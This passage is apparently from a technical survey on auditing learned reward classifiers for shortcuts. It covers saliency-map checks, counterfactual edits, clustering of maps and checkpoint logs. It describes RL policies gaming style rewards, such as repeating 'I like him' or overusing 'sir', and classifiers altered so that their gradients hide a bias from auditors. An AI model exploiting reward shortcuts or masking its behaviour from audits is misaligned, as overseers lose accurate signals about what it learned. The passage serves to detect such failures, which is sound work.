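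Text seems to cause less trouble here. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) scrambled a BERT sentiment classifier from the top layer down. The median cosine similarity between the original and new integrated-gradients maps was close to zero. They point out that embeddings have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and that positive and negative products tend to cancel when summed into one number per token. But their averages come from only ten sentences, and the products don't cancel this way in unsigned maps.

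Later work shows that the result also depends on how we run the check. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. The measure of similarity matters too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a type of image map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full scrambling, although the overlap between the brightest tenths of the maps was only 0.109, where chance is 0.10. Cosine similarity can easily stay high when all the values are positive. For example, the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the same values in reverse order, but their rank correlation is −1. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids the structural similarity index, citing evidence that it too can stay deceptively high.

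Passing such a check is necessary but not sufficient, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist. Plain gradients passed the check in 2018, but in the 2022 study they highlighted tags that the network ignored.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

A more general objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether a feature's attribution can tell us how the score would respond if the feature changed within some range. Their main theorem says that it can't do so better than random guessing, under four conditions:

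- The method is *complete*, which means that its values add up to the score for the input minus the average score for the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that we are asking about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks are.

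"Random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose we want to tell models whose score rises with a feature from models whose score falls. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of recognizing a falling model, and *specificity* is the lowest probability of recognizing a rising one, where each minimum is over all models of that kind. The theorem says that for any rule based on the attributions,

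$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

For example, suppose a reply has one token with a one-dimensional embedding $x = 1$, and the baseline is $x = 0$. Classifier A's score stays at 0 until $x = 0.6$ and then rises by 5 per unit, so it is 2 at $x = 1$. Classifier B's score climbs from 0 to 4 at $x = 0.6$ and then falls by 5 per unit, so it is also 2 at $x = 1$. Integrated gradients gives the token a value of 2 in both cases, but a slight increase in $x$ from 1 raises A's score and lowers B's. The plain gradients at $x = 1$, which are 5 for A and −5 for B, show this difference.

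The theorem doesn't cover derivative saliency, whose values don't add up to the score, or gradient times input, which is complete only in special cases such as a weighted sum. Bilodeau and colleagues prove separately that the plain gradient reliably shows whether a score is sensitive to a small enough change. This guarantee is of limited use for text, where replacing or deleting a word is a large change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that plain gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its gradient is bounded and changes smoothly. For a reward classifier, we usually don't know how smoothly the score changes between one word and another.

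The 2022 theorem also concerns the worst case. It proves that misleading models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. To see whether it does, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, with no text. They tested whether attribution could identify which features affected the output and in which direction. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another complete method, were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the image datasets.

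They recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, and they prove that this works for scores that can't change too abruptly. But it can require a lot of computation. In one example, testing ten features with a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) applies more broadly, to any way of ranking features. It gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. In requests, "could" and "please" often occur together, so one trained classifier might rely mostly on "could" and another, equally accurate, on "please". A faithful map would then differ between them. Training several classifiers shows whether a finding comes from the data or from one training run. But the policy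 gets its reward from only one classifier, so that classifier's map still matters even if the others' maps differ.

### Altered gradients

A classifier's predictions don't determine its gradients. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered a BERT sentiment classifier so that it gave the same label as the original for 99% of sentences but had very different gradients. A stop word (a common word such as "the" or "of") had the highest absolute gradient times input in 13.9% of sentences before the change and 97.2% after. For an LSTM, the share rose from 0.9% to 71.2%.

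This is possible because real words occupy only scattered points in the embedding space. The score can stay almost the same at those points and change steeply around them, and the derivative measures that steepness.

Wang and colleagues also showed that the alteration can hide a bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, on data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. In the original classifier's gradient maps, gender pronouns received 15% more attribution than the average token. In the altered classifier's maps they received 56% less, so an auditor could easily have missed them.

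Integrated gradients resisted this kind of tampering much better than the plain gradient, even though the 2022 impossibility theorem covers it. Stop words ranked first in 10.0% of its sentiment maps both before and after the alteration, although a stronger version raised this to 46.7%. The alteration doesn't affect LIME, but other researchers have found ways to fool LIME. Wang and colleagues advise using several methods that are as different from each other as possible.

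A team has little reason to worry about deliberate tampering if it trains its own politeness classifier, but more if it downloads a reward model from someone else. Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients in ordinary language models also often highlight function words at the start of a sentence, so strange maps don't prove tampering.

### Errors made by readers

People can misread a map even when its values are right. The experiment with randomly coloured sentences was the first of three by Schuff and colleagues. In the second, 25 German speakers rated how important words were to a fact-checking model, again with random colours. In the third, 60 people saw real values from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings also rose gradually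 as people worked through the 150 sentences, so the same map might seem more alarming late in an audit.

The participants' comments suggest that some mixed the model's reasoning with their own. One person gave a full stop only 3 out of 7, despite its red colour, because they were unsure why it would be important. In an audit, this habit would hide the faults that matter, since a politeness reward that depends on a full stop is probably broken.

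Jacovi and colleagues reproduced the effects of word length and viewing order with Wikipedia texts and SHAP values. They also found an effect of capitalization, as in the German study. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, so bars are safer than coloured words for politeness maps. Showing each reader the replies in a different random order would keep the upward drift from favouring particular replies.

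### Symptoms, causes and checks

The table also includes saturation and the loss of sign, which come from the choice of score and of reduction.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The maps look reasonable, but replies get worse as the reward rises | The mapped replies don't contain the shortcut | Map the highest-scoring replies, and search the training data for patterns that predict the label |
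| A suspected word is bright | The classifier uses the word, or the method highlights it regardless | Map the same reply with a classifier that had no chance to learn the shortcut |
| The token ranking survives random weights | The map reflects the text | Don't use this method for this classifier |
| Similarity stays high after scrambling, but the top tokens change | The similarity measure is unsuitable for positive values | Compare ranks, and compare the overlap of top tokens with chance |
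| Integrated gradients and the plain gradient have opposite signs for a word | The score changes direction between the baseline and the text | Try another baseline, and run the classifier on changed replies |
| The top word differs between equally accurate classifiers | Several words carry the same information | Train several classifiers, and treat the words as a group |
| Stop words or first words are brightest in most maps | Noisy or altered gradients | Compare with integrated gradients and with LIME |
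| All tokens are faint in a reply with a reward near 1 | Saturation of the probability | Differentiate the log-odds |
| A bright word could be raising or lowering the reward | The map shows absolute values | Use a signed method |
| Readers disagree with the printed values | Word length, neighbouring colours or the readers' own opinions | Use bar charts, and have readers rank the words from the numbers |

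## Testing the highlighted tokens by editing the response

A saliency map can suggest how a learned reward works, and running the network on specially built inputs can test that suggestion. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did both for a gridworld, a game in which an agent moves around an 11 × 11 grid to reach a goal block. The goal starts in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from one image taken before each move and one taken after.

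The game's rule depends on the earlier image, which shows where the goal was before the agent covered it. But the network's gradients were much larger for the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which gives a reward of 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in ordinary play, where the goal disappears only when the agent covers it, so they used three hand-made inputs to tell the rules apart.

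| Input | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Negative |

The network penalized visible goals rather than rewarding the agent for reaching one. The gradients had shown which image mattered, but not how the network used it.

Blurring parts of the screen in the Atari game Seaquest showed that the score display affected the predicted reward most. The displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network can predict the reward just by detecting that some pixels have changed. Without the display, its output became much noisier. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the network relied on the ball, and removing the score made no difference.

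However, a large change in a reward network's output doesn't always change the policies trained on it. In a gridworld with two goals, the network output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, instead of the correct 1 and 0. Policies trained on these outputs did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because the output was still higher when the agent reached a goal. In Seaquest, policies trained on the learned reward scored 712 with the display and 540 without it, compared with 1,746 and 934 for the true reward. So removing the display, the network's main cue, did not make the learned reward do worse relative to the true one.

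For a politeness classifier, an edit matters most if it changes which replies score higher. Adding 0.1 to every reply's score would not change their ranking. A bonus for "sir" is more serious because the policy can raise its reward by using the word.

### From a highlight to a claim that can fail

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers interpret saliency maps of game-playing policies. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that a policy notices a diver but mistakes it for an enemy.

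Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: the highlighted feature, what the network has learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the policy has learned to aim at such gaps. If so, the highlight should move with the gap. When they shifted the bricks sideways within the game itself, the highlight became weaker on one side and stronger on the other. The highlight depended on where the gap was, so the explanation didn't hold in general.

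In the maze game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The policy then played worse, to varying degrees, but the highlight on the score barely changed. Changes in saliency had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.27 with changes in the policy's results. The policy did depend on the display, but the brightness of the highlight didn't show how much each alteration would hurt performance. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't explain behaviour by themselves.

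These tests were on policies, but the three-part form also works for a reward. The bright "sir" in Niu and Bansal's heatmap fits at least two claims:

- The classifier has learned to reward "sir" wherever it appears, so adding the word to a hostile reply will raise the score.
- The classifier has learned to reward "sir" as part of a respectful reply, so adding it to a hostile reply will leave the score low.

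Either claim could turn out to be false, because each predicts the score of a reply that the heatmap didn't cover.

### Four edits

A *counterfactual edit* changes one feature of a response to measure the effect on the score. The table shows four edits that test the word "sir" in "yes sir i will take care of it".

| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the marker | "yes i will take care of it" | Whether this reply's score depends on "sir" |
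| Replace it with a neutral word | "yes tom i will take care of it" | Whether any form of address would do as well |
| Insert it into a rude reply | "get out of my sight, sir" | Whether "sir" earns reward without politeness |
| Rewrite politely without it | "of course, leave it with me" | Whether politeness earns reward without "sir" |

Deleting tokens can't show on its own whether the reward tracks real style or relies on a shortcut. Of the two invented classifiers from the discussion of the heatmaps, one rewards "sir" only in replies that aren't hostile, while the shortcut classifier rewards it in hostile replies too. Deleting "sir" from the polite reply lowers the reward from 0.88 to 0.50 under both. Inserting it into "get out of my sight" distinguishes the two, because only the shortcut classifier's reward rises.

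The position of an inserted marker also matters. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found opposite ratings for "please" at the start of a sentence and within one, so a test of "please" should try both positions.

Some markers are also hard to remove without changing the meaning. *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing* (2020) points out that deleting "just" almost never changes a sentence's meaning, but deleting "could you" from "could you clarify?" makes the sentence ambiguous. Replacing "could you" with "can you", which is rated nearly neutral in the corpus, would preserve the meaning better.

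We should choose the replies and edits before looking at the scores. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) built on the gridworld study by generating pairs of action sequences automatically. Its method looks for alternatives that are close to the original, short and realistic, and that receive a very different reward. The first three criteria also suit a test of "sir". Selecting for a large difference in reward helps to explain a reward, but in a test it would exaggerate the marker's average effect.

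### Is the word worth more than the style?

Suppose we write a polite reply and a rude one, each with and without the marker, and get these invented scores:

| | With marker | Without marker | Value of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite reply | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Rude reply | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Value of the style | 0.15 | 0.45 | |

The marker word raises the reward by (0.40 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.55 on average, and politeness raises it by (0.15 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.30, so the word affects this reward more than the style does.

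Polite-RL's formula, 2.0 × (R − 0.5), would give the rude reply with the marker a weight of 0.6 and the polite reply without it a weight of 0.1. Training would therefore reinforce the rude reply with six times the weight of the polite one.

The marker adds less to the polite reply's score partly because a probability can't go above 1. Log-odds have no upper limit, and on that scale the marker adds 2.74 to the polite reply and 3.58 to the rude one, an average of 3.16, while politeness adds 1.98 on average. The marker has the larger effect on both scales here, but with other scores, which effect is larger could depend on the scale. The policy's reward is the probability, so that scale matters more for predicting what training will do.

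A single set of four replies could easily be unusual. A real test would use perhaps 100 sets and report the average effects with confidence intervals. People would also need to rate the same replies, because a marker can make a reply more polite. If adding "sir" turns a curt reply into an acceptable one, the score should rise. A gain of 0.70 indicates a shortcut only if people find the reply about as rude as before.

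The comparison also depends on how different the polite and rude replies are. If the rude replies are only slightly curt, politeness will seem to matter little under any classifier. Using several degrees of rudeness and publishing the replies would make the result easier to interpret.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a two-by-two test of a different reward. The researchers trained a small language model to write answers that a larger one would mistake for its own. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the larger model assigned to having written the answer. To test whether this reward favoured correct answers or just a certain look, the researchers took 100 correct answers in each of four domains and made three variants of each: one with an error, one with an added opening line, and one with both.

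| Domain | Average drop from the error | Average change from the opening line, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 2.51 | 0.78 |
| Programming | 2.81 | 0.60 |
| Database queries | 4.28 | 0.57 |

Correctness mattered more than the opening line in every domain, the reverse of the invented politeness example. But the researchers tested only one fixed line per domain, so other kinds of formatting might matter more. For commonsense and mathematics, they changed only the final answer, which then contradicted the reasoning before it, and the larger model may have been reacting to that contradiction. A politeness test could have the same problem if we made a reply rude by adding "you idiot" to an otherwise courteous sentence.

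### Deleted words and unnatural text

Deleting a word often leaves a text that nobody would write. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's output for such texts depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. If the score drops after "sir" is deleted, the broken sentence may therefore be part of the cause.

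Removing whole sentences does less damage than removing individual words. Rychener and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, compared the embeddings of normal and edited texts and found a distance of 8.6 between the two groups when the edits removed words and 4.1 when they removed sentences. So if "thank you for your help" is a full sentence, it is better to delete all of it than just "thank".

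*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that models can behave strangely on such fragments. It introduced *input reduction*, which repeatedly deletes the least important word, as measured by gradient times input, for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. We might expect the remaining words to be the ones that matter most.

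The words left after input reduction were usually nonsense. One model answered questions about a passage, including "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to "did", yet the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A search for the shortest possible inputs produced an average length of 2.3 words for questions about passages or images, and 1.5 words for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

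People couldn't do the tasks with these fragments. Their score on the passage questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to give low confidence on meaningless input. When they trained the models to be less confident on reduced inputs, the shortest passage questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall.

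Deleting a word can also abruptly change the importance of the remaining words. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. A map of the original reply may therefore not show which words matter after several deletions, so it is safer to recompute the map after each one.

Input reduction might cut a reply down to "sir" and the Polite-RL classifier might still give it a high reward. This would show that the word alone is enough to earn the reward. We would still have to insert the word into a hostile reply to learn whether it outweighs an insult.

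### When one "sorry" is enough

Niu and Bansal show saliency maps for three replies. One reply contains "sorry" twice, and its map highlights both. Suppose a classifier gives log-odds of 2 to any reply with at least one "sorry" and 0 to any other reply.

| Version of the reply | Log-odds | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both uses of "sorry" | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only the first | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only the second | 2 | 0.88 |
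| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

Deleting either "sorry" changes nothing, because the other is enough. If we tested the words only one at a time, we would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores apologies.

Gradients can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and both gradients are zero.

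The remedy is to delete every occurrence of the marker together, along with close substitutes such as "i apologize", and then restore them one at a time. Testing every combination doubles the number of versions of a reply with each added group of words, from 32 for five groups to 1,024 for ten.

Deletion overstates the combined effect of two words when a classifier rewards them only together. If "could" and "please" add 0.4 to the reward only when both are present, deleting either one lowers the reward by 0.4. Adding the two effects would give 0.8, twice what the pair contributes.

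### Rewrites that change too much

A language model can rewrite a reply more naturally than a rule that deletes words, but it may also change the length, tone or spelling. Atrey and colleagues call a test *fat-handed* if it changes other relevant features along with the intended one.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *RATE*, using film reviews and a reward model. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. That change should not affect the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by two points.

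They solve this by rewriting the text twice. They asked GPT-4o to make the corrected review begin with a vowel again, and the result scored −5.6. The two rewrites have the same score and neither has typos, so comparing them gives the correct answer, zero. As they added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the one from two rewrites stayed close to it.

They also tried the method on a sentiment classifier used as a reward, which is closer to the politeness case. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Simply comparing long and short reviews then made length seem important, but the double rewrite kept showing that length had almost no effect.

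To test politeness, we would rewrite a polite reply to be rude, rewrite that one to be polite again, and compare the two rewrites. Reber and colleagues prove that this method works on average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effects on the reward simply add to the effect of the intended change. The first condition could easily fail here, because a language model may lengthen replies when making them polite and shorten them when making them rude. The comparison would then also measure the effect of length. We can check for this by comparing the lengths of the two rewrites.

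Automatic filters can catch some bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less dependent on shortcuts, rejects an edited response if it is empty, is identical to the original, or shares too few tokens with it. In structured subjects such as mathematics and code, the edit must also keep every number. If no valid edit remains, *DynaCF* sets the response's shortcut sensitivity to zero. This avoids unfair penalties during training, but an audit should record such a response as untested.

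### Automated editing in 2026

UNMASK, the shortcut search by Ravuru and Srivastava, also automates the editing. GPT-4o makes a small edit to remove a suspected pattern without changing the correct label. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still applies. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

UNMASK counts a pattern as used by the classifier if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and if the drop is statistically significant. The table shows four of the ten patterns from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with a label in the data, and a ratio of 1 means no association.

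| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (points) | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" first, then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

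The pattern with the strongest association in the training data was the only one that failed for both classifiers. This suggests that correlation in the training data is a poor guide to what a classifier uses, but the evidence is weak because the test had only 27 pairs of texts and a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

UNMASK also tested sentiment classifiers and confirmed none of five patterns on single sentences and none of eight on full film reviews. The average changes were 0.26 and 0.67 points, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because words like "excellent" express the sentiment itself and aren't shortcuts.

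A simpler explanation may be that the edits replace one marker with another. One of the patterns for full reviews covers only "excellent", "fantastic" and "amazing", so replacing "excellent" with "outstanding" would remove the match but keep the sentiment. The classifier could then give the same score even if it relies heavily on such words. A politeness rewrite could likewise replace "sir" with another marker of deference, so we should check the rewrites for these before concluding that "sir" doesn't matter.

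A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each one contributes. In a test on toxic comments, removing interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect was not statistically significant. Edits also can't show which parts of the network respond to a pattern. Finding those parts requires patching the network's internal components.

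Testing an explanation by both adding and removing the feature it names rules out many explanations that sound reasonable. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) asked GPT-4o why a reward model preferred one response to another, then added the behaviour GPT-4o named to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both scores moved as predicted for only 35% to 38% of the explanations. For explanations from smaller language models trained on the results of such tests, the figure was 38% to 48%. Some explanations may have failed because the rewrite left out the intended behaviour or changed something else.

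## Maps over many responses and during training

Editing a response can test whether a word affects the reward, but someone has to suspect the word first. A single map is a poor guide to which words to test, because the map of the next response might look quite different. Maps of thousands of responses can show which tokens the classifier repeatedly responds to, and how those tokens change while the policy trains.

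### Turning each map into a vector

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, combined maps in four steps:

1. Compute the L2 norm of the gradient for every token in a text.
2. Make a vector with one entry for each token in the classifier's vocabulary. If a token occurs more than once in the text, use its largest value.
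3. Keep the five largest entries and set the rest to zero.
4. Divide the vector by its length, so that texts with large gradients don't dominate.

Suppose the only bright words in one reply are "thanks", with a saliency of 4, and "sir", with 3. The vector's length is 5, so dividing by it gives entries of 0.8 and 0.6. In another reply, the only bright words are "sorry", with 4, and "sir", with 3. The replies share only "sir", so the dot product of their normalized vectors is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It would be 1 if the replies had the same bright words with saliencies in the same proportions, and 0 if they had no bright words in common, regardless of their other words.

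The researchers then grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats. The tokens with the highest mean saliency in a cluster roughly indicate what the texts in that cluster share.

### The film-rating cluster

Ebert and colleagues tried this on a BERT sentiment classifier with 93% accuracy on film reviews. They took 2,500 reviews that the classifier had labelled negative and sorted them into five clusters.

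| Share of reviews | Tokens with the highest mean saliency |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

Four of the clusters contain words of criticism. The smallest contains reviews that state a rating, such as "4 / 10". Other researchers had already found this shortcut by reading reviews, but the clustering separated it without anyone naming it in advance.

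To measure how well it did so, Ebert and colleagues used text patterns to find the 245 reviews in the sample that contain a rating. They also clustered the same reviews using other kinds of vectors. In the table, precision is the share of a cluster's reviews that contain a rating, and recall is the share of the 245 reviews that fall in the cluster. Each row describes the cluster with the highest precision.

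| Contents of each review's vector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top five tokens by L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Top five tokens by integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Word-label statistics | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Average word embedding | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| BERT's own summary of the review | 0.12 | 0.58 |

A random group of reviews would have a precision of about 0.10, so every row except the first is close to chance. The word-label statistic is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often a word $x$ and a label $s$ occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

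$$\text{PMI}(x;s) = \log\frac{p(x,s)}{p(x)\,p(s)}$$

The token "3" also occurs in many positive reviews, so its PMI with the negative label is low. A map can still show that "3" matters in "3 out of 10", because a token's derivative depends on the words around it.

Half of the reviews with ratings were in other clusters. Most of those reviews had at most one digit among their five brightest tokens. Either the classifier relied on other words in them or the maps missed the digits, so the size of a cluster is a poor estimate of how often the classifier uses a shortcut.

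The failure of integrated gradients is consistent with the planted-shortcut results, where the L2 norm worked better for BERT. The quality of the clusters depends on the accuracy of the maps, so maps of a politeness classifier need to come from a method that has passed the planted-shortcut test on that kind of classifier.

Clustering can also expose faults in the data. In a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, a plot of the vectors showed a dense group of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:". These software-generated comments made up more than 1% of the test set. In the politeness corpus, the same method might have found "what have you tried?", a neutral phrase that Niu and Bansal had to remove from their list of polite sentences.

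### Suspect words and puzzling scores

Averaging the vectors gives a list of words to test. Ebert and colleagues averaged them over all the toxic comments in the training data and took the ten tokens with the highest averages among those that occurred at least 20 times. They inserted each token into 10,000 non-toxic comments, then masked the same tokens in toxic comments.

| Source of the words | Change in probability of "toxic" after insertion | Change after masking |
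|---|---|---|
| Highest mean saliency | +41 points | −34 points |
| Highest PMI with "toxic" | +31 points | −22 points |
| Identity terms, such as "gay" and "muslim" | +6 points | −12 points |

The saliency list was the best guide to which words affect the classifier, but it consists of swear words and insults such as "idiot", which a good toxicity classifier should respond to. A similar list for politeness would probably begin with "thanks" and "sorry". We could use it to choose words to insert into hostile replies, but not to determine which of them are shortcuts.

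The vectors can also help explain a single strange score. The toxicity classifier labelled the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" toxic. The nearest toxic comments in the training data contained swear words that people had broken up with spaces or symbols, which left "ck" as a separate token. The researchers found a likely reason among the neighbours for 22 of 28 puzzling errors, and for 20 when they used PMI vectors. The film line about the flask sounds civil but got a very low score from the Polite-RL classifier, and we could look for a reason in the rude training requests nearest to it.

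These vectors ignore word order, position and length. A request that begins with "please" and one that contains "could you please" may end up in the same cluster, although people rate them very differently. Giving "please" at the start of a sentence its own entry would fix this case. A classifier that rewards long replies would be harder to detect, because its saliency maps may not highlight any particular token.

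### The policy that added "I like him"

The classifier's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so the map of any given reply never changes. But training moves the policy towards writing whatever earns a high score, including phrases that were too rare at the start for anyone to have mapped them.

Su, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Stylistic Dialogue Generation via Information-Guided Reinforcement Learning Strategy*, saw this when they reran Polite-RL on Chinese dialogue to produce replies that sounded as if a woman or a man had written them. Six annotators labelled a reply female if a man was very unlikely to have said it, and male in the reverse case. The researchers kept replies on which at least five annotators agreed, and trained a BERT classifier that reached 91.7% accuracy. The reward was the classifier's score for the desired gender.

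The policy learned a simple way to earn the reward. The female version answered "I went to the school. I like him. I like him." when asked what it did in the morning, and "I have already got up, I like him, I like him." when told that someone gets up at five. The male version added that it was "a straight man". Each of these replies starts with something generic and ends with a phrase that would fit almost anywhere.

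Five annotators rated each reply for style (3 is neutral, 5 is very strong) and quality (5 is perfectly human-like). The last column shows how varied the word pairs in the replies were.

| System | Style | Quality | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.01 | 3.19 | 67.8% |
| Polite-RL | 4.11 | 2.32 | 55.0% |
| Restricted exploration | 3.84 | 3.01 | 74.8% |

People also found the style stronger, so the classifier's score was at least partly right, but the quality of the replies fell. When annotators ranked replies on style and quality together, they preferred Polite-RL to the base model for the male style but slightly preferred the base model for the female style. On average, training for five emotions, such as anger and happiness, also raised style scores from 2.82 to 4.47 and lowered quality scores from 3.09 to 2.35.

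In Niu and Bansal's original experiment, quality did not fall. The language, style and classifier were all different, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A statement about the speaker may be easier to attach to any reply than a polite phrase.

Su and colleagues published no saliency maps. Maps of the base model's replies would probably not have revealed the problem with "him", because a generic reply such as "I have already got up" doesn't contain the word. Maps from partway through training could have shown "him" highlighted in more and more replies.

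### Letting the policy explore only at style words

The remedy in the last row of the table restricts where the policy can explore. Su and colleagues counted a word as a style word if its PMI with the style was at least three quarters of the highest value for that style. During reinforcement learning, the sampled reply copies every neutral word from a reply in the training data, and the policy generates words only where that reply has a style word.

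For example, "My husband and his friends" has two style words, "husband" and "his". A policy that is learning the male style has to fill the gaps in "My … and … friends", and could earn a high reward with "My wife and her friends", but it can't add a sentence at the end. This restriction applies only during training, so the trained policy writes whole replies.

To test whether the choice of positions matters, the researchers also let the policy explore at random positions, with a probability of 0.2 for each word. Quality was about the same, at 2.94, but style fell from 3.84 to 3.43. Copying most of the original reply therefore seems to protect quality, while exploring at style words strengthens style.

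The remedy has two weaknesses. PMI ignores context, which is why it missed the film ratings, and the classifier still rewards the same markers. For example, when someone says they get up at five, the improved female version replies, "I am a woman who never gets up late." The marker now fits the conversation, but it is just as blunt as "I like him".

### A log for each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from partway through training. To catch a drift like the one in Su and colleagues' experiment, we could give every checkpoint the same 1,000 prompts and record four things:

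- the tokens with the highest mean saliency, together with the phrases they occur in;
- the share of replies that contain each of these tokens;
- the mean reward before and after neutralising the tokens, for example by replacing "sir" with a name;
- human ratings of style and quality for a random subset of the replies.

If a token occurs in 10% of 1,000 replies, the standard error of that rate is about one percentage point, so a real rise soon becomes noticeable. The table shows an invented log for a politeness policy.

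| Step | Mean reward | "thanks" | "sorry" | "sir" | Reward with all three neutralised | Human politeness | Human quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0.46 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.61 | 11% | 12% | 8% | 0.53 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 12% | 14% | 61% | 0.54 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

In the first 2,000 steps, the reward rises by 0.12, and more than half of that gain remains without the three words. People also find the replies more polite. In the next 2,000 steps, the reward rises by another 0.17, but only 0.01 of that gain remains without the three words. "Sir" now appears in most replies, people find them no more polite than before, and quality has dropped. We should go back to the checkpoint at step 2,000 and test "sir" with edits before training further.

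We neutralise the same tokens in every row so that the rows are comparable. When a new token enters the list at step 4,000, we recalculate the earlier rows with that token neutralised too. This takes little compute because the replies are saved.

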